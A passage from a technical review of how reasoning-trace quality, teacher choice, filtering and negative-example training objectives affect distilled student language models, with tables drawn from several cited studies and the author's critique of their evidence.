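Havrilla and Iyer also deleted lines from their program-written traces, a different kind of damage from scrambling digits. They varied the chance that each line was deleted and the share of examples they damaged. Accuracy on addition barely changed as long as some examples stayed intact. When they damaged every example, accuracy fell to 60% at a deletion rate of 75%, much worse than when they deleted every line and left only the answers, which gave up to 91%.

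Havrilla and Iyer attribute the dip to the varying form of the traces. A ten-line trace can lose its lines in 1,024 patterns, which are all equally likely at a 50% deletion rate, while at 100% only one is possible. If variety alone caused the dip, results would be worst at 50%. That was roughly true for median finding, but for addition the low point was nearer 75%, so the missing content probably matters too. When fewer lines survive, the student has more to work out between them.

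Variety alone also can't explain the damage. Mixing traces that have gaps with complete ones adds variety, yet it did no harm on addition. Inconsistent traces seem not to hurt the student if one complete form appears often enough for it to learn.

Havrilla and Iyer saw a similar dip when they deleted lines from the addition examples in GPT-4's prompt. Accuracy fell as some examples lost lines, then rose again as the rest did too. The maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues also did worst on sets that mixed matching and swapped traces. In all three cases, the consistent set did well partly because the model could manage without the trace. GPT-4 can add unaided, and the Pythia model learns addition almost perfectly from clean bare answers. It learns median finding poorly from bare answers, so for that task a set with every trace deleted would be consistent but nearly useless.

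### Perplexity and starting loss

The argument for matching traces to the student is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Researchers usually measure this closeness by the student's loss per token before fine-tuning, or by perplexity, the exponential of that loss.

A perplexity of 1 means the student would have predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 4 means it gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one quarter, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity depends on the student as well as the text, so the same trace can have a low perplexity under one model and a high one under another.

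Chandra and colleagues tested the effect of fit by rewording. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions to the MATH training problems, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details, and then trained students on the originals or the paraphrases. They did the same with the human solutions to the Python tasks in MBPP. These are the best scores, in percent:

| Test and student | Human solutions | Paraphrased human solutions | Model's correct-answer traces |
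|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 37 | 34 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 47 |

Paraphrasing helped every student model, and for Gemma-2-9B the paraphrases beat the larger model's own solutions. Since the mathematics was supposed to be identical, this is good evidence that wording matters, but much weaker evidence that it matters because of fit to the student.

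The paraphrases lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop in loss of 0.03 per token. The human solutions had a starting loss of 0.86 and the model's correct-answer traces 0.57, so rewording closed about a tenth of the gap. Yet it brought half of the benefit for Gemma-2-2B and more than all of it for Gemma-2-9B. If fit caused the gains, rewording should have brought only a small part of the benefit.

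The comparison is rough. A starting loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.4, not 4.0, so the figures for the human solutions must come from different models or different ways of counting tokens. A large change in a few important words could also have little effect on the average.

The paraphrases changed at least two other things. Chandra and colleagues print an example whose prompt asks for a fixed closing line. The human solution ends with a boxed answer in an ordinary sentence, and the paraphrase adds the requested line. A student that learns to finish in the requested form may give more answers that the grading program can read. Adding the same line to the human solutions without rewording them would show how much of the gain comes from the ending. The paraphrases also presumably had a more uniform style than the originals, because one model wrote them all, and that consistency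 could explain some of the improvement.

Starting loss poorly predicts how well students do on the other datasets in the same paper. The six sets that Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote ranged from entirely correct-answer to entirely flawed. All six had a starting loss between 0.55 and 0.59, but the students' scores on MATH500 ranged from 8% to 23%. A quarter of the set with the lowest loss of all was deliberate nonsense.

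Training on a model's own correct solutions, which should fit it best, gave no clear advantage over training on another model's. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% after training on its own correct solutions and 23% after training on those of the 27-billion-parameter model. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, because the small model solved only 1,295 training problems and the large one solved 5,809. Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well on its own correct solutions (23%) and on Gemma's (22%). A familiar style may help a student at the start, but it can't supply mathematics the student doesn't know.

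### Strong models and good teachers

If a trace's value depended only on its correctness, the model that solves the most problems should make the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared three reasoning models as teachers. They had each model answer the same kinds of questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on its answers, once with code questions and once with mathematics. Before this training, the student averages 31.2 on their eight tests.

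| Teacher | Teacher's own average on 12 tests | Student trained on its code answers | Student trained on its maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45.2 | 29.0 | 30.6 |

Guha and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can be a better teacher, but QwQ-32B is hardly weaker than DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's higher overall average comes from three tests, where it leads by 9 to 22 points. QwQ-32B averages 3 points higher on the other nine and does slightly better on the mathematics tests, where its students gained most. The result shows little more than that overall averages are a bad guide to small differences between teachers.

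Claude 3.7 is a better example of a strong model that taught badly. Guha and colleagues trained students on the 1,000 s1K questions, using answers from different teachers. The student trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 63.6% on GPQA, and the one trained on Claude's scored 51.5%. Yet Claude itself scores about 76% on GPQA Diamond with a large enough thinking budget, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's 73.7%. The students do rank in the same order as their teachers on mathematics, where Claude solved 51.3% of AIME 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 76.0%.

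Students trained on traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored below the untrained model. The teacher's own average was low because it often leaves out the marker that labels a block of text as Python, and the testing software then counts the program as wrong. For this reason it scored 0.8% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems, but it scored 68.0% on AIME 2025, higher than both of the other teachers.

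The student trained on Phi's code answers averaged 0.5% on the code tests, down from 17.3% before training, presumably because it had learned to omit the marker too. The same student improved on mathematics and science. A filter that ran Phi's programs could have kept all of these traces if its software was less strict about the marker. A simple rule that inserted the marker might have prevented the drop.

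Format explains less of Phi's failure in mathematics. The student trained on Phi's mathematics answers averaged 49.0% on the mathematics tests, compared with 71.6% for QwQ-32B's student and 46.3% with no training. The gain was only 2.7 points, although Phi itself solves two-thirds of AIME 2025. The cause is unclear, but Guha and colleagues used the same sampling settings for all three teachers, which may not have suited Phi.

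### Two teachers, the same questions, all answers right

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, ran a much larger comparison of teachers, using only traces that reached the right answer. They collected about 500,000 hard mathematics problems and, for each one, a trace from DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) and one from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. No trace was longer than about 32,000 tokens. They trained four students on each teacher's traces and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests.

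| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |

Students trained on the gpt-oss traces did better in every case, by about 5 points for the Qwen models and 21 for Llama. Filtering for correctness couldn't have separated the two sets of traces. The difference is larger than most of the gaps in mathematics between students trained on correct-answer and wrong-answer traces from a single strong teacher. Neither longer training nor raising the limit on the students' answers from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens closed it.

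The students fitted the worse data more closely. Their training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. These are losses during training, not at its start, but they contradict the simple rule that students learn better from traces they can predict easily.

Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the low loss to dilution. Most tokens in a long trace are routine, like the 5 after "3 + 2 =", and add almost no loss. The loss is concentrated in words that affect where the reasoning goes next, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in DeepSeek-R1's traces or "Thus" and "yields" in gpt-oss's. The average loss on such words after training was similar for both teachers, at 1.53 and 1.78, but DeepSeek-R1's traces had more routine text between them, which lowered the overall average.

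Padding a trace with routine tokens can strongly affect its average loss. As an invented example, suppose two traces each contain 100 decisive tokens with a loss of 2, and the rest of their tokens are routine, with a loss of 0.05.

| Trace | Decisive tokens | Routine tokens | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 100 | 900 | 200 + 45 = 245 | 0.25 |
| Compact | 100 | 300 | 200 + 15 = 215 | 0.54 |

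The decisions are equally hard to predict in both traces, but the padded trace has less than half the average loss. A developer who chose traces for low perplexity would pick the padded one, and could lower its perplexity further by adding more easy arithmetic.

Li, Xi and colleagues also had another DeepSeek model sort the steps in the traces into four kinds: proposing a new approach, deducing something from the current one, verifying and backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, so it often dropped an idea before working it out. A Qwen3-8B student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was also more likely to follow one proposal with another, and it sometimes returned to an idea it had abandoned.

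They then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained again. Scores fell noticeably more for the students of gpt-oss than for those of DeepSeek-R1, where a few scores rose. A trace evidently doesn't have to be complete to be useful, but how much it can lose depends on how tightly its steps are connected. Li, Cao and colleagues similarly found that deleting a third of the steps lowered scores by only a few points.

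The experiment doesn't prove that form causes the whole gap, because the steps in the gpt-oss traces may contain fewer mistakes as well as fewer changes of direction.

### Filters on form and filters on truth

Guha and colleagues ran their answer-filtering experiment on mathematics, code and science answers. The first two filters below check whether an answer is right, and the other five depend on its form. Each number is the change in the student's overall average compared with removing answers at random.

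| Filter | Maths answers | Code answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT model accepts the answer | −1.6 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Answer agrees with the majority of 16 | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Text resembles a reasoning model's | −0.9 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Keep the shortest | −0.5 | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| Keep the longest | −1.1 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Remove non-English answers | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Remove long paragraphs | −3.6 | −9.5 | −0.6 |

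Most of these changes are too small to interpret, since the standard errors of the scores are 0.3 to 0.5 points. In the code column, keeping the shortest answers and keeping the longest both beat random removal. Shorter and longer answers can't both be better, so the random set was probably unlucky. Neither sort of filter reliably improves scores.

The exception is the paragraph filter, which did real damage. It used GPT-4o-mini to identify and remove answers containing a block of more than 750 words without a blank line. A long program with no blank lines might count as such a block, so the filter might have removed solutions to harder coding tasks, though Guha and colleagues don't examine this. Shortness alone wasn't the problem, since the filter for short answers did no harm. That filter kept eight of the sixteen answers to each question, so the mix of questions stayed the same, while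 the paragraph filter could remove a question completely.

The language filter was also less exact than its name suggests. It had GPT-4o-mini check whether the answer contained only one language, so an answer entirely in Chinese could pass.

A filter meant to check correctness can accidentally select for format. Guha and colleagues filtered the OpenThoughts-114k data with Math-Verify, a program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the reference, and kept 83,000 examples. The student trained on them scored 55.0% on MATH500 with the usual grading program and 82.2% with Math-Verify. A student trained on the full set, which a language model had checked, scored 84.4% and 89.0%. The first student had probably learned to write its answers in a layout that Math-Verify could parse but the usual program often couldn't, so the 55.0% alone would exaggerate how much the filter hurt its mathematics.

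Even the markers around the thinking may affect the results. Guha and colleagues replaced one pair of markers with a simpler pair and retrained a 7-billion-parameter student. They judged the results roughly equivalent, and on most tests they were, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 41.8% to 33.6%, a drop of about 42 of the 511 problems. This could be chance variation between training runs, but it is larger than the effect of most of the filters in the table.

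### Long traces and wandering ones

Long traces might be worth removing because they take more compute to train on and many of them ramble. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 traces from OpenThoughts3 and dropped all those above a given length. In a separate run, they kept every example but removed self-reflection phrases such as "wait" and "but wait".

| Training traces | Average length in tokens | Student's average score |
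|---|---|---|
| All | 11,593 | 51.4 |
| None over 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 42.3 |
| None over 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 39.9 |
| None over 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 34.2 |
| Self-reflection removed | 328 | 26.3 |

The strictest length limit lowered the student's average score by 17 points, or 33.3%. (The four scores printed beside this average fall by 28.5%, so it probably includes other tests.) Wrong answers tend to be long. On AIME 2024, the project's earlier 7-billion-parameter model used about 9,000 tokens when it was right and 19,500 when it was wrong. A length limit on unfiltered traces therefore probably removes many errors, but the student still did worse with one.

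The limits also shrank the dataset and probably removed the hardest questions, so length isn't the only possible cause. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of self-reflection either. Deleting a few reflective words could not make a trace 35 times shorter, so the procedure must have cut most of the reasoning too. When Li, Cao and colleagues removed only the reflective words, their student model lost little performance.

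Li, Xi and colleagues separated length from wandering more carefully. They measured the share of steps in each DeepSeek-R1 trace that contained words like "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively", and trained students on either the half of the traces with the lowest share or the half with the highest. For comparison, they also removed the longest 20% of traces.

| Student and answer limit | All traces | Least-branching half | Most-branching half | Longest 20% removed |
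|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 57.4 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | 49.5 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | 54.9 | 55.8 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

Removing the longest traces lowered the average by 3 to 6.5 points. Having less data probably didn't cause the drop, since 400,000 traces remained. Removing the traces that branched most raised the average by 1 to 2 points. Smaller cuts worked about as well or better, and the best removed only the 10% of traces that branched most, which gained 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B with the longer limit.

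Li, Xi and colleagues' second measure compares the number of steps in DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss's traces for the same problem. Dropping the 10% with the greatest excess of steps improved results by 1.5 to 3 points. Neither filter overlapped much with the length filter, so both were selecting for something other than brevity.

The individual gains are modest next to the noise. The printed uncertainties on AIME are 0.03%, which is impossibly small for 32 attempts at 30 problems. They are probably fractions, so 0.03 would mean 3 percentage points. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single score. In all nine comparisons that Li, Xi and colleagues made, the less-branching subset scored higher than a more-branching one of the same size.

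The filter targets branching, where a trace keeps switching to new ideas. A trace can check its work often, which LIMO praises, without branching. Verifying and backtracking together made up under 5% of DeepSeek-R1's steps, and gpt-oss did even less of each.

Filtering also didn't make DeepSeek-R1 as good a teacher as gpt-oss. The best filtered set raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.4 to 59.6, while the unfiltered gpt-oss traces raised it to 62.7. Filtering closed less than half of the gap between the two teachers, so either the keyword count misses much of the wandering or the gpt-oss traces have other advantages. A developer who can choose between teachers will probably gain more by testing a few on a small student than by filtering the output of a worse one.

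## Wrong traces as labelled negative examples

Plain SFT trains the student to imitate a wrong-answer trace, so the student gains only from the parts worth copying. Those parts are evidently substantial, since *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also found that students trained only on wrong-answer traces kept most of the gain. Other training objectives teach the student to avoid the same trace, so the value of a bad example depends on the loss as well as on the example.

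### One formula, three uses

Take a problem with a correct-answer trace $y^+$ and a wrong-answer trace $y^-$, and write $\ell(y)$ for the student's average log-probability per token on a trace. The simplest objective that uses both is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell(y^+) + \lambda\,\ell(y^-)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the correct-answer trace and lowers that of the wrong one. The weight $\lambda$, usually below 1, sets how strongly training lowers the wrong trace's probability. Setting it to 0 ignores that trace, as a correctness filter does, and setting it to −1 gives plain SFT on both traces.

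The first term has a floor, because no probability can exceed 1, but the second can fall without limit. If the student already gives the correct trace a typical probability of 0.5 per token, predicting it perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.69. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, cutting the wrong trace's typical probability from 0.5 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 5.0, and cutting it by another factor of a thousand lowers it by 5.5 more. If the negative term is too strong, the student improves its loss mainly by making the wrong trace extremely improbable. The two traces share most of their vocabulary and notation, so this can destroy the student's ability to write either.

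Penalties also differ in which tokens they affect most. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes down the student's score for a token in the wrong trace when the student gives that token probability $p$.

| Penalty | Push | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$, as above | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| $-\log(1-p)$, known as unlikelihood | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
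| $p$ itself | $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first penalty keeps lowering the probability of tokens the student would almost never write. The second is strongest on near-certain tokens, which are mostly punctuation and routine words. Pei, Wei and colleagues warn in *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) that this can severely damage a model's basic command of language. They compare the student's predictions under a normal prompt and one that tells it to reason carelessly, penalise only the tokens the careless prompt makes more likely, and cap the penalty. This raised average scores across seven mathematics tests by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

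### When the good answer falls too

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs, trains the student to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong traces, relative to the gap at the start of training. This training signal weakens as the gap grows. The gap can widen even when both log-probabilities fall, as long as the wrong trace's falls faster.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) produced this failure with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Their theory predicts that the preferred answer's probability falls more when the model represents the two answers similarly. That is a worry for reasoning data, where a nearly correct solution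 may match a correct one for most of its length.

Keeping a separate term for the correct trace helps, because a fall in its probability then costs something. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) adds a limit as well. Its objective combines the SFT loss on correct traces with

$$\max\big(m - (\ell^+ - \ell^-),\, 0\big)$$

where $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the averages over correct and wrong traces for the problem. Once the gap reaches the margin $m$, this term is zero and the pushing stops. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), a negative term with no such limit stayed stable, which the paper credits to the positive term and to a student that started with the same weights as the models it was learning from.

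### Eight times the data

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, gave early evidence that a student's own mistakes could be worth a lot of data. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invent problems like those in GSM8K and MATH and write solutions. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models in three ways:

1. They fine-tuned each student on the large models' solutions.
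2. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from that student, kept up to four different correct ones, and trained on those. The result matched ordinary SFT on twice as many invented problems.
3. They also used the student's wrong solutions as negatives, with a form of DPO that works on single steps. The result matched SFT on eight times as many problems.

The eightfold figure refers to the amount of data, not accuracy, and extra data improved accuracy only a little here. By Setlur and colleagues' fitted curves, training on eight times as many problems would cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A student model that failed half the MATH problems would still fail about 45% of them.

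The doubling came partly from fit. The student's own solutions were more probable under the original model than the large models' solutions were, and even with one solution per problem they made better training data, by more than a point. This supports the role of fit more clearly than Chandra and colleagues' experiments did.

But adding more correct solutions to a fixed set of problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually raised the error rate. Setlur and colleagues blame useless or false steps in solutions that pass the answer check. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, receives $45 from relatives, and needs to know how much more to save. The student model's solution wrongly calculates that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, never uses the 200, and still reaches the right answer, $5. SFT on such a solution also teaches a model to treat the correct step after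 the false one as following from it.

They tested this by inserting misleading steps into solutions that still reached the right answer. A student trained on these did worse than the SFT student that supplied the solutions, although every trace would have passed a correctness filter. Then training with step-level negatives improved accuracy by more than 6%.

### Finding the step that failed

Ordinary DPO, which contrasts a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one, did not beat SFT in these experiments. Setlur and colleagues argue that it makes every step of the correct solution more likely, including useless ones, and every step of the wrong solution less likely, including sound ones.

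Yuan and colleagues' trace about nested sets, for instance, is sound except where it says that $5^{10}$ ends in 0. A penalty on the whole trace also discourages its correct plan and its nine correct digits. Setlur and colleagues instead estimate $Q_i$, the chance of reaching the right answer if the student continues from step $i$, and score the step by how much it changed that chance:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

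With invented probabilities, the trace might look like this:

| Step | Chance of a right answer from here | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the formula for the total | 0.90 | – |
| Gives the last digits of $2^{10}$, $3^{10}$ and $4^{10}$ | 0.90 | 0 |
| Says that $5^{10}$ ends in 0 | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| Adds up the digits and answers 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

They estimate the chances by having the student finish the solution many times from each step. In practice, as a rough substitute for the full scores, they cut the wrong trace just after the step where the chance first reaches its lowest level and pair that fragment with a correct solution. They prove that DPO on ideal pairs, which share every step up to the critical one, is equivalent to SFT with each step weighted by $e^{A_i/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, so steps that improve the student's chances count for more and a step like the false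 $5^{10}$ counts for less.

Traces with correct answers can also supply negative examples. Cutting these traces at their first doubtful step and using the fragments as examples to avoid further reduced the error rate on MATH at every dataset size.

The estimates can be misleading, though. If the student usually recovers from a useless step, its continuations still reach the right answer, so training may reinforce the step. On a toy path-finding task, negative examples did not help a student that had been overtrained with SFT, because its memorised steps all looked successful.

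### Reinforcement Distillation

Whereas Setlur and colleagues took their wrong solutions from the student, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the teacher's failures. Its method, Reinforcement Distillation, trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, first with plain SFT on correct-answer traces, then on correct and wrong traces together, using the two-term objective above with $\lambda$ set to 0.8. The student's performance collapsed when the negative term was too strong.

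The two-stage student did better than one trained by SFT alone, and better than students whose second stage was DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO. In the published version, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report 83.1% on MATH500 after training on 131,000 traces from the Open-R1 dataset. That matches DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size, which trained on 800,000 examples. The comparison with SFT alone is much better evidence that the wrong traces helped, because DeepSeek's student differed in the amount of data and the selection of problems and traces as well as in the objective.

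Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, explain why the order of the stages matters. They saved the right and wrong answers that a teacher produced during its own reinforcement learning and trained five small students on them. DPO alone matched or beat SFT for most students, but it left Gemma-2-2B at 4.3% on MATH500. Starting with SFT on problems the teacher always solved raised that to 17.1%. Of the five students, Gemma had assigned the correct traces the lowest probability, and DPO seems to work badly when the student finds even the preferred trace unlikely.

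Yet for Gemma, plain SFT on the correct traces to which it assigned the highest probability beat the two-stage recipe by 4.7 points, so Gemma gained more from correct traces chosen for fit than from learning from wrong ones. Averaged over all students, the recipe scored 0.4 points below ordinary distillation from the finished teacher in mathematics and 0.9 points above it in programming. Using the wrong traces avoided the need to generate new data but didn't clearly make better students.

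### Whose mistakes, and how plausible

Reinforcement learning can take the idea further, because it penalises the student only for mistakes it has just made. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of MATH test problems before training, 74.1% after training with rewards alone, and 75.7% after training with penalties alone. GRPO, a standard method that uses both, reached 76.3%.

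Zhu and colleagues' best mixture gave the positive term a weight of 0.1 and the negative term full weight, while Xu and colleagues reduced the weight of the negative term. The difference between their penalties is enough to explain this. Zhu and colleagues penalise $p$ itself, so the push against a mistake weakens as the mistake becomes rare, and mistakes that the student no longer makes drop out of its training data. Stored teacher traces remain in the training data, and a penalty on $\log p$ keeps pushing against them.

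The kind of mistake matters as well. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer. They used these as negatives for three students that had already been through reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tried ordinary wrong answers as negatives and plain SFT on wrong traces. These are averages over five mathematics tests and two science tests. (The printed averages divide the seven scores by eight, so they are lower.)

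| Student | Before | SFT on wrong traces | DPO, ordinary negatives | DPO, plausible negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 43.3 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on ordinary negatives lowered every student's average. Students trained on plausible negatives scored 1 to 5 points higher than those trained on ordinary ones, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than students with no further training, a difference that could easily be chance. Di and colleagues argue that a student learns little from rejecting an obvious blunder. Their explanation doesn't necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' theory, which predicts worse results when the wrong and correct solutions are similar in the student's internal representation. A wrong solution can look convincing to a judge and still differ from the correct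 one in that representation.

### What a wrong label costs

These results weaken the case for deleting wrong-answer traces, because a deleted trace can't show the student which step to avoid. But using those traces as negative examples makes accurate labels much more important. If a checker rejects a correct trace, filtering loses one example, and a student trained on the rejected traces with plain SFT still learns from it, but a negative objective trains the student away from sound reasoning. If most of Tian and colleagues' "wrong" mathematics traces were right, as their error labels suggest, penalizing that set would have done real damage.

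When Di and colleagues stopped requiring the negatives to have wrong answers and trained the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs, its average on the five mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement, it rose to 34.5. The loss from unreliable negatives was about five times the gain from reliable ones, although Di and colleagues don't report how many of the negatives were actually correct. Xu and colleagues used two checkers to label their traces, a sensible precaution for this kind of training.

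Reinforcement learning seems to tolerate more label errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on program tests whose verdicts were deliberately corrupted. The model's best average reward was 0.89 when the checker passed 5% of bad answers and failed 5% of good ones. It was 0.87 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.78 when both were 50%, which makes the verdict random. All three results come from a single random seed.

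*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) offers a reason. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer misleads the student only if the student sometimes produces that answer and is rewarded for it. Otherwise the problem only wastes computation. A stored set of labelled traces lacks this protection because the student trains on every mislabelled trace in it.
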